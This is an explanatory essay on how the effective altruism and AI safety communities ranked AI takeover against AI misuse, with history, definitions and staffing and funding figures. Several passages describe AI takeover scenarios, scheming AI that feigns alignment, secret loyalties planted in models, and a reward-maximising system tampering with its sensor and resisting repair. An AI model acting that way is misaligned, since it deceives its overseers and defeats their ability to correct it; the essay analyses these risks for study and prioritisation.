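# How the effective altruism and AI safety communities have ranked AI misuse against AI takeover

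## What misuse and AI takeover mean, and how they differ

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems take control away from humanity in pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. In misuse, the systems follow the instructions of someone who wants, for example, to seize a country or start a pandemic. The effective altruism and AI safety communities have worried about both, but for most of their history they worried much more about takeover.

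Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money or working time would do the most good, and then direct it there. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy analysts and funders who try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or factory farming, and many safety researchers have no interest in effective altruism. But the communities share funders, forums and staff. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, bases its list of pressing problems mainly on research and advice from people who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk. One of these sources is Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes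 how one method of choosing problems led 80,000 Hours from global health to AI.

### How the communities rank problems

The method compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* defines scale as how many people a problem affects, how severely and for how long. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives relative to its size. Solvability is the hardest to define precisely. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation quantified it in 2017 as the share of the problem that would go away if the world doubled the resources spent on it. That share might be 10% or more for an easy problem and about 1% for a hard one.

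A hypothetical example shows how the three work together. Suppose one problem causes 100 units of harm and has 1,000 people working on it, while another causes 50 units and has 50 people. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on either would prevent a tenth of its harm. If progress is proportional to effort, one more person prevents 0.01 units of harm on the first problem and 0.1 units on the second, ten times as much. So a ranking of priorities can differ from a ranking of dangers, and someone can consistently believe that AI takeover is the greater danger and that the next recruit should work on misuse.

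Scale also depends on whether humanity recovers. A global catastrophe does enormous damage worldwide, as a pandemic that killed a billion people would, even if civilisation rebuilt itself within a century. An existential catastrophe, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopian society as existential too. Many people in both communities care a great deal about future generations, so they see a vast difference between the two kinds of catastrophe. This distinction is separate from the one between misuse and takeover. A terrorist attack would have to be extraordinarily lethal to be existential, whereas a permanent dictatorship could qualify without killing many people.

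### Whose goal does the harm serve?

The simplest way to tell the two risks apart is to ask whose goal the harmful act serves. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, either because they want the harm itself or because they want something that requires it. If the act instead serves a goal of the AI's own that its developers and users did not intend, the problem is misalignment.

Misalignment is common and mostly harmless. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users because training rewarded flattery is misaligned, but nobody expects it to take over. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain decisive, lasting control over humanity in pursuit of goals that no person gave them. Many accounts of how that could happen involve scheming, where a misaligned AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues its own goals.

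In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes AI takeover from a group of people using AI to seize power, and from the spread of AI making the world too complex for people to steer. He then describes three kinds of loss humanity could suffer. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, because they lack food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

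Bales also points out that the usual argument needs a further step to get from AI systems seeking power to humans being disempowered. AI systems might seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This is power to do things, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer could get rich while other people get healthier. The further step could be that AI systems would control people to use their labour or stop them interfering, or would take scarce resources that people need.

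The first of these routes requires AI systems strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance no threat. Force also has to serve them better than trade. Disenfranchisement becomes plausible mainly if the systems have goals that reach over long periods and large scales. Bales treats whether they will as an open empirical question, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. None of this refutes the worry about takeover, but it shows that a lot has to go wrong before AI systems with odd goals and some power come to rule the world.

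A human dictator with an AI army would cause only one or two of the three kinds of loss. The dictator would dominate everyone else and might well incapacitate them, but humanity would keep its influence over civilisation in Bales's sense, because one human's whims still count as human influence. This would do little for the rest of humanity, though some people in this debate think it matters whether a human of any sort remains in charge.

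### Two kinds of misuse

Misuse covers two very different dangers, both of which have a person or group behind them. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control of a state or of the world. A coup is one form, and a power grab that ends in control of the whole world is a human takeover. In destructive misuse, someone uses AI to carry out an attack that kills large numbers of people or wrecks infrastructure, for example with a biological or cyber weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues call the first "top-down" misuse and the second "bottom-up" misuse.

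The culprits differ first in how much power they start with. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* locates the danger in the companies that create advanced AI and others who control it, a small group. Destructive misuse is open to far more people, including lone extremists, who have no realistic part in a power grab. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and equipment to make new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. This effect is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from AI, compared with other available tools. The line between strong and weak actors is rough, since states can also commit destructive misuse, and at least fifteen countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century.

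People who carry out mass attacks and people who seize power have opposite motives. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people and seriously injured thousands because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. Someone who stages a coup wants the world to survive so that they can rule it. A power grab therefore threatens humanity's future mainly because the new regime could last, whereas an attack does so mainly through the deaths it causes.

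A safeguard against one kind of misuse may do nothing against the other, or make it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend biosecurity, identity checks on customers, and limits on access to the most dangerous systems to guard against attackers, but identity checks would not stop the head of an AI company. To guard against rulers, they want democratic accountability and checks on whoever controls the systems. They warn that a government that keeps AI in the hands of a trusted few to stop terrorists could help bring about a permanent totalitarian regime.

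Power concentration is broader than a power grab. It means that a few people come to make all the important decisions, whether they seize power or accumulate it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes: power grabs, wealth so great that its owners can bypass existing institutions, and the erosion of everyone else's ability to understand events and coordinate. One successful coup would not concentrate power to this degree, because no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today.

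### Two earlier ways of sorting the risks

Specialists have proposed finer schemes than the question about goals, and these handle some cases better. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from the already standard division between misuse and accidents, which Open Philanthropy had used in much the same form in 2016. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accidents meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the typical example was a self-driving car that misreads the road. By these definitions, an AI takeover is a very large accident and a power grab is misuse.

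Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm. Analysts of misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and analysts of accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful. But the harm would often occur even if that person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third view, which they called structural and compared to asking why a slope is so steep rather than who set off the avalanche. Their example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to start a war even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

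From that angle, the plotter in a power grab is still guilty of misuse, but the plot is possible because an army or a civil service no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of people. Stopping one plotter leaves the same opportunity for the next. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, warns against treating structure as a third category beside the other two. It points out that an analyst can look at any risk in this way, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural.

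Hendrycks and colleagues sorted AI risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control. Organisational risks are accidental, as when a laboratory with a poor safety culture leaks a dangerous model. Rogue AIs are an internal risk, because the danger comes from the system's own goals. This improves on the 2019 scheme by separating AIs with their own aims from ordinary malfunctions. But it still groups power grabs with bioterrorism under malicious use, although they differ in actor, motive and remedy.

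Applied to the dangers at issue, the definitions give the following result.

| Danger | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Whose goal the harm serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Accident | Rogue AIs | The AI system's |
| AI-enabled power grab | Misuse | Malicious use | The person's or group's that seizes power |
| Destructive misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | The attacker's |
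| Slow loss of human influence, with no culprit | Structure | AI race | Nobody's |

Negligence fits badly into a choice between misuse and accident. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads the post as saying that much of the existential risk, perhaps most of it, could come from events that are negligent but unintended. A company that releases a system it knows may be unsafe does not want a disaster, but calling the result an "accident" understates the company's responsibility. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the law's scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence down to pure accident. That scale is good for assigning blame, but blame matters less for telling takeover from misuse. If a reckless company loses control of a misaligned system and the system takes over,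 the result serves the system's goals, however much the company is at fault.

### Four hard cases

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, which someone deliberately builds into an AI system. For instance, an executive might train a company's models to advance his interests once the government is using them. This looks like scheming from the outside, since the system deceives its users and most of its developers and waits for a chance to act. The goal comes from the executive, though, so under these definitions the case is a power grab. But an auditor who finds a hidden objective in a model may not know whether a person planted it or training produced it by chance. Finding the objective matters more to her than knowing where it came from, and 80,000 Hours suggests that making it harder to tamper with an AI system's objectives could reduce both risks.

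Suppose a misaligned AI offers a general the presidency in exchange for the access it needs, and he agrees. Each believes it is using the other. The natural way to decide whether this is misuse or AI takeover is to ask who would prevail if they fell out, but that may not be clear until afterward. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can hardly use other people to keep it in check. A plan that begins as misuse could therefore become an AI takeover without the plotters noticing.

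Some people conclude from such cases that the distinction is not very useful. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, reports two complaints in *New 80k problem profile*. The first is that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, so observers could not tell the two apart at the time. The second is that it would not matter much who won, since most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The first seems right about many scenarios, but it is a weaker objection to using the distinction in planning beforehand, when a funder still has to choose between research on an AI's motives and checks on the people who run it. The second depends on how bad a human ruler would be compared with a misaligned AI, which people in both communities disagree about.

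The third case is a government that entrenches itself with obedient AI. The systems watch the population, censor the news and replace the officials who might have refused an order. This is clearly not AI takeover, because the systems work as intended, and better alignment with their operators would only make them more useful to the regime. Whether it is a power grab depends on legitimacy, which the question about goals doesn't settle. An elected government may start with surveillance against terrorists, stay within the law and never stage anything that looks like a coup. 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by the head of state is "blurry and political". As a partial test, Bales suggests that power over people is plausibly illegitimate if its holder can use it against their interests or without responding to them. By that standard, a government's entrenchment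 becomes a power grab when citizens lose the means to remove it, which may be years before the government does anything terrible.

In the last case, people lose power without any person or AI setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments that depend on taxes from labour have a reason to keep workers content. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms have good reason to replace their staff, as do ministries to hand their decisions to faster systems, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. People could stay comfortable for a long time and still lose their influence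 over how society is run. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish gradual disempowerment from both deliberate misuse and a sudden takeover by misaligned systems because it needs no coordinated attempt to seize power. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, and they argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The harm would serve either no one's goal or millions of separate small goals. 80,000 Hours notes that the same forces could leave all power with AI systems or with a handful of people, and it treats gradual disempowerment as a problem that overlaps with extreme power concentration but is distinct from it.

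It seems right to keep this danger separate from AI takeover as well. Counting it as takeover would put it on the misalignment side of the ranking, even though the usual work on misalignment would not remove it.

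## How misalignment became the main concern, 2000 to 2022

The ranking goes back to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its first aim was to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any intellectual task. They say it turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's own writings put the change earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design for a safe system, he was already asking whether an AI would be benevolent or hostile, and by 2004 he thought humanity was on course for extinction.

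### Why Yudkowsky put terrorists second

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. His answer was roughly that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown into better versions of themselves. He considered this a life-or-death question, but thought it was harder and more urgent to work out how to specify any goal at all that would not lead to human extinction when a very powerful system pursued it. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody solved that technical problem, he argued, it would make no difference what the designers wanted.

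If the designers' wishes don't affect the outcome, it hardly matters whether their intentions are bad. People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of smiley faces, and that the outcome for humanity would be the same. He thought brilliant, well-meaning researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital were far more likely to get there first, so he would worry about those researchers before he worried about terrorists. He also suspected that people liked the question because it gave them an excuse to argue about politics.

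He did imagine terrorists who could solve the technical problem. He thought people that careful might also fear their own moral errors and so build in safeguards against them. He asked what advice he would give such terrorists, and concluded that he should follow it himself. He was hopeful in assuming that technical skill and moral caution often go together, and someone with enough money could hire the skill.

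Yudkowsky gave more attention to would-be rulers than to terrorists. The paper has a recurring character called Dennis, who believes he ought to own the world. Two of Yudkowsky's aims were to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting goals. He wrote that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and that they could switch the system off but would be taking over the world if they steered it once it was running. He held the same view in a later blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he ruled out building an AI to serve its programmers' favourite ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism.

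The field's founding text discusses the risk of human takeover and includes a design meant to prevent it. But the protection depends almost entirely on the builders. Yudkowsky relied on their professional ethics, an off switch and perhaps a trusted "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before it became irreversible. He proposed no outside body with the power to stop a team that ignored these safeguards.

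He left tyranny until later partly because of the order of events. He observed that plenty of revolutionaries sit in cafés planning a new world, and that most of those who win power do great harm with it. Failure at that last stage is rarer only because few people get that far. Similarly, nobody can misuse a superintelligence until somebody has worked out how to make one pursue a chosen goal. A person could accept this and still believe that an AI-backed dictatorship would be terrible.

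Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected at the time in *SIAI CV critique* that a small group would never get to decide such things. The American government had once moved against a researcher's encryption device because it threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes. Hibbard expected the defence establishment to see what true AI meant for national security and to take over any small project that came close to building it. On this view, the political question of who controls the system comes up before anyone finishes the technical work.

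In a chapter he drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) also argued that few people would push a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but many more might push it if they were confident that it did something else. He thought people were especially prone to this mistake with AI, because they unconsciously expect any intelligent thing to resemble a person, while the range of possible minds is enormous. Researchers could assemble a working system without understanding it and sincerely believe that it would be friendly.

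This argument gives some reason to rank misalignment above destructive misuse, but much less reason to rank it above power grabs. People plotting to seize power want a world left to rule, and they may fully understand what their actions will do.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

The Singularity Institute mainly feared an intelligence explosion, an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines clever enough to improve themselves would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this fear to a much wider audience. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. According to Campos and Schiff, the book drew largely on ideas that he and others at FHI had discussed with MIRI's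 members for more than a decade.

Bostrom argued that AI could advance very quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that this could leave a single system with overwhelming power and the wrong goals. In one of his deliberately simple examples, a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. In another, an AI asked to evaluate a famous mathematical conjecture turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In both examples, the harm comes from the intense pursuit of a flawed goal, not from a misunderstanding.

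Bostrom's book separates two problems of control. The sponsors of an AI project have to make sure that the developers act in the sponsors' interests, and the project as a whole has to make sure that the superintelligence acts in the project's interests. He regarded the first as a familiar management problem with familiar remedies, and spent most of the book on the second, which he considered new. This is a reasonable way for a scholar to divide up the work, but it assumes that the sponsors' own aims are acceptable. Solving either problem would make things worse if the sponsors wanted to rule the world.

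*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a preliminary review by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then housed at the charity evaluator GiveWell. It called the book *Superintelligence* the most detailed argument for a particular AI risk, though the reviewers did not accept all of the argument. The other risk it presented was that governments or other organisations could use advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of social control.

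The reviewers gave several examples. Governments could use machine learning to sift vast amounts of surveillance data, and AI could make cyberattacks more dangerous. An advanced system might also manage a country's military strategy, and a rival that expected this might no longer trust its own nuclear deterrent. As far as the reviewers knew, such dangers had not been a major focus for MIRI or FHI and had received less analysis and debate than loss of control. The reviewers still judged these dangers "potentially as important".

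That judgement came from a conversation with Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He reviewed and approved the paragraph, according to a footnote in a later copy of the review, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Amodei thought military and strategic uses might be among the most serious and least studied dangers of advanced AI, but also among the hardest to address. The research topics he suggested with Jacob Steinhardt, another adviser, were all technical, including teaching algorithms to learn values, making their decisions easier to understand, and getting them to recognise when they might be badly wrong.

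### Karnofsky's three risks

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority the following year, and Karnofsky explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His reasons mattered because he had co-founded GiveWell and spoke for a very large potential funder. He began with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and thought there was at least a 10% chance it would arrive within 20 years. He expected the effects to be mostly good, and divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and everything else.

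Karnofsky discussed misuse first. Transformative AI could speed up the development of other enormously powerful technologies, and authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power might get hold of them. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it could be permanent. But in his view, misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies, though it was worth asking what anyone could do about it in advance.

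He used "accidents" mainly to mean what this debate now calls misalignment. A system might pursue the goal its programmers had written down even if it differed from the one they had in mind, or it might behave well in tests and badly when circumstances changed. Testing might miss the problem, because harmful behaviour could appear only once the system was sophisticated enough and had access to the real world. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal could learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Companies or countries might skip precautions that took time if they were racing each other.

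Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall likelihood of such a catastrophe was not high, because he expected people to take measures against it, but that the stakes could still make the risk very important. He had found very large differences of opinion about this and thought he might change his own mind within a year or two. One of his reservations about the whole undertaking was that truly catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent.

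The remaining category included job losses and inequality. Karnofsky gave these a lower priority because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract attention from other people anyway. He placed both misuse and accidents in the group with the highest stakes. He did not rank accidents above misuse when discussing scale, and someone who read only that discussion might even guess that he ranked misuse higher.

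The difference comes from what Karnofsky thought a funder could do. He could list research problems related to accidents, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that progress on them was possible straight away. He had only a preliminary feeling that there was useful work to do on misuse. He wanted policy experts to think through different scenarios and consider how governments, companies and researchers should respond, and he said he was particularly interested in ways to minimise future misuse. But Open Philanthropy was still having its first conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about.

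He also worried that funding work on misuse could do harm. The people Open Philanthropy paid to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible, which could bring on government regulation. He thought regulation would probably be unhelpful at that stage, since it might slow down useful systems that posed little risk or drive research abroad. But exaggerated stories about AI had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so he thought careful analysis might improve matters, even if the analysts simply advised governments to wait.

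Finally, Karnofsky argued that technical work on accidents could help with misuse indirectly. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn to misuse. If accidents proved to be a large and difficult problem, the work on them would be extremely valuable. Either result favours starting with accidents. But the argument assumes that misuse can wait until researchers know how hard accidents are to prevent, and it leaves out what an equally early start on misuse might achieve.

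In the terms that effective altruists use to compare problems, then, he treated misuse and accidents as roughly equal in scale, and ranked accidents higher mainly because he considered them more solvable. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI takeover is the greater danger, and it should be easier to overturn, since a good research programme on misuse would be enough to do so.

### One problem had a discipline to go to

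*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published a few weeks after Karnofsky's post, gave accident research the list of problems it needed. Amodei, Christopher Olah, Steinhardt and three colleagues wrote it, and Karnofsky added a link to it within days. The paper describes five ways a machine-learning system could cause unintended harm and suggests experiments on each. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to care about vases, or cover up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. The paper mentions abuse of AI systems to attack or harm people near the end, in a list of other topics that different researchers were studying. The six researchers clearly knew about misuse, and Amodei had warned about some of its gravest forms a year earlier, but the experiments a graduate student could take from the paper were on accidents.

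*Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) divided the subject into misalignment risks and strategic risks for an audience of effective altruists. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to transformative AI. They include arms races, pre-emptive conflict and misuse, such as when a government or company gains a strong advantage in AI and uses it against most people's interests. Dewey, who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, discussed strategic risks first because, he said, they had "historically been less emphasized in the EA community".

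Open Philanthropy planned to build fields of experts on both groups of risks before transformative AI arrived. This was fairly straightforward for misalignment because academic machine learning already had people with the right skills. A funder could support professors and their students and help them meet at workshops. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and Dewey was planning a fellowship for doctoral students.

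On strategic risks, Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". The field would need people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology, and machine learning, and no university department seemed to have such people. The work so far was scattered and experimental, consisting of support for FHI, a few small academic grants, and conversations with government groups, think tanks, and companies. When an audience member suggested that strategic considerations might be the biggest risk of all, Dewey did not disagree, but replied that nobody yet knew what to do about them, so the first step was to develop experts who would work on them full time.

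This helps explain how misuse could remain a second priority even among people who took it seriously. Money and talent went to problems where funders could see how to use them. Each new misalignment researcher could then supervise students and propose further problems, while the study of misuse still had no established place in academia.

### Worries about dictators and attackers

Some people in and around these communities worried much more directly about misuse. The founders of OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory started in 2015, feared what would happen if a single company or person controlled AGI. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that year that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Musk in an email that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared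 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and they objected for the same reason to a corporate structure that would have let Musk become a dictator himself.

The emails became public only in 2024, through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but the broader concern was already known. Dewey told his 2017 audience that OpenAI saw openness as a good starting point because wide access to information and technology could keep power from becoming too unequal. He added that someone more afraid of a single hostile actor would prefer to keep the technology closed. OpenAI's founders therefore worried about power grabs enough for it to shape the company, but they responded by trying to build AGI before the people they distrusted did.

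In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report devoted to destructive misuse. It came partly from FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, both central to the existential-risk community. The report covers threats to digital, physical and political security, such as automated phishing, drone attacks, and surveillance combined with targeted propaganda. But it looks only about five years ahead, at technology that already existed or plausibly soon would, so readers could take all its warnings seriously and still regard AI takeover as the main threat to humanity's long-term future.

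Allan Dafoe looked further ahead in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which FHI published later in 2018. He discussed AI-reinforced totalitarianism and instability between the great powers alongside unsafe races to build AI. He treated the politics of advanced AI as a field with its own open questions, which was close to what Dewey had wanted a year earlier. But the agenda did not rank misuse above misalignment, and many of its questions were about the conditions under which governments and companies would make AI safe.

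### Numbers for loss of control

The next influential texts estimated how likely a catastrophe was. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Unaligned AI was the largest contributor, at one in ten. Engineered pandemics came next among the risks he named, at one in thirty. Ord meant these figures as rough indications of his own judgement, but they were easy to remember and people often repeated them.

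Ord's categories also affect how large misuse looks. A terrorist attack with a virus designed using AI would presumably count under engineered pandemics. He discussed lasting dystopias in a separate part of the book, and his table of risks has no line for them. Because misuse of AI is spread over several headings and misalignment has its own, readers can't compare the two from the table.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for AI takeover risk into six steps. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible to build capable, planning systems by 2070. Each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps. He put the chance that people would have strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, and the chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones at 40%. He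 gave 65% to misaligned systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, 40% to this growing until it disempowered all of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The report made the case for worrying about AI takeover much easier to criticise, since sceptics could say exactly which number they thought was wrong. By design, it left out people who seize power using AI systems that obey them, which was a sensible limit for a report on one risk. But no report of similar standing estimated the risk of AI-enabled power grabs in these years, so funders had a detailed estimate for takeover and only general warnings about coups.

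In 2022, 80,000 Hours published its longest problem profile, on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. Hilton, who wrote it, said in the announcement that the risks could arise accidentally, for example if nobody solved the technical problems of AI safety, or deliberately, for example if AI worsened conflict between countries. He guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, though he reported that experts' estimates ranged from as low as 0.5% to well above 50%. His figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't separate out misuse. The profile's main argument was about systems that make plans and seek power. Totalitarian surveillance and new weapons came afterwards, as further reasons for concern.

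The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put loss of control ahead of misuse even more visibly. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views about AI. In the announcement, it described two great dangers, that people could lose control to AI systems and that those with a lead in AI could gain massive power and misuse it. But its central question was how likely loss of control was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund's own answer was 15%, and it gave no matching figure for concentration of power. The fund collapsed along with FTX two months later.

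### Was misuse overlooked?

The people who put misalignment first knew about misuse but gave it a lower priority. Yudkowsky answered a question about terrorists in 2004, Karnofsky listed misuse before accidents, and the Future Fund described concentration of power alongside loss of control.

The two communities seem never to have compared misuse and takeover with much care. GiveWell's 2015 review ends with a list of open questions, the last of which is how large the risk from intentional misuse is compared with the risk from loss of control. None of the influential texts that followed, up to 2022, estimates both risks. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment had to come first, and Karnofsky that technical research was something a funder could usefully support. Neither argument depends on misuse being the smaller danger. Hilton later counted about 300 people working directly on existential risk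 from AI, roughly two-thirds of them doing technical safety research.

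## How much money, staff and priority each risk received

A count of technical researchers is only a rough measure of how strongly the communities favoured misalignment, because some technical research, such as the search for hidden objectives in AI models, also helps against misuse. Better measures are the number of people who worked on each risk, the money it received, its place in published rankings, and how likely researchers thought it was, though all four have serious weaknesses. Together they show that the communities put far more effort into misalignment than into AI-enabled power grabs. The gap between misalignment and destructive misuse is much harder to measure and probably smaller.

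### People

Hilton's figure of 300 people in 2022 surprised at least one reader, who asked how AI could have been at the top of the effective altruist agenda for most of a decade and still have so few people working on it. Hilton replied that he was counting only people who worked directly on AI safety, which excluded, for instance, the time he had spent writing about it himself. A few months later, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised the figure to the equivalent of 400 full-time workers.

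Later totals are higher. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The analysis covered only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, so Qureshi thinks the true number is closer to a few thousand. 80,000 Hours gives an upper limit of 10,000 for the number of people working to reduce risks from AI. Looser definitions explain part of the increase, but the field also grew quickly.

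None of these totals separates misalignment from misuse, and they would be hard to divide afterwards. The 2025 analysis sorts technical organisations by type of research, such as interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) or evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave). Many of these methods apply to both risks. The count of AI safety researchers also includes some who study jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse), although that work protects mainly against misuse.

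The clearest comparison comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control, where control means limiting the damage a misaligned system could do. It puts the number working directly on how to stop people using AI to concentrate power in the tens. In its profile of extreme power concentration, it says it knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations, even fewer of them full time. If a few dozen means about 40, alignment and control had about 25 times as many people.

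The real ratio could be higher. When a reader asked Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, whether anyone had counted the people working on each type of risk, he said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment, and he thought many of the other key risks got less attention.

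But the figure for power concentration leaves out a lot of relevant work. Judges, journalists, civil servants and academics all help to keep power from becoming too concentrated, but 80,000 Hours excludes them because they aren't focused on what AI could do. A lawyer who defends the limits on a president's powers isn't counted, although those limits might matter a great deal if a president tried to stage a coup with AI. No comparable group protects the world from scheming AI systems in the course of their ordinary jobs. The 25-fold gap therefore exaggerates how unprotected the world is against power grabs, though it is probably about right as a measure of what the two communities chose to work on.

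### Money

It is harder to say where the money went, because there seems to be no public breakdown of grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that separates misalignment from misuse. Producing one would be difficult because a grant to a university lab, for example, may pay for several students, whose projects can change from year to year and may be useful against both risks.

Funding and effort generally favored technical work, though the amounts are less clear. In 2017 Dewey described large grants to technical groups and only scattered support for work on strategic risks, which included misuse. Campos and Schiff looked at the whole philanthropic sector concerned with extreme risks from AI and found its efforts "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". Power grabs are in large part a social issue, since the obstacles to them include laws, military chains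 of command and officials' willingness to refuse orders.

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on power concentration, a $4 million programme, though it added that more funding was available privately. A chart in its career guide gives a figure of $1 billion for alignment and control.

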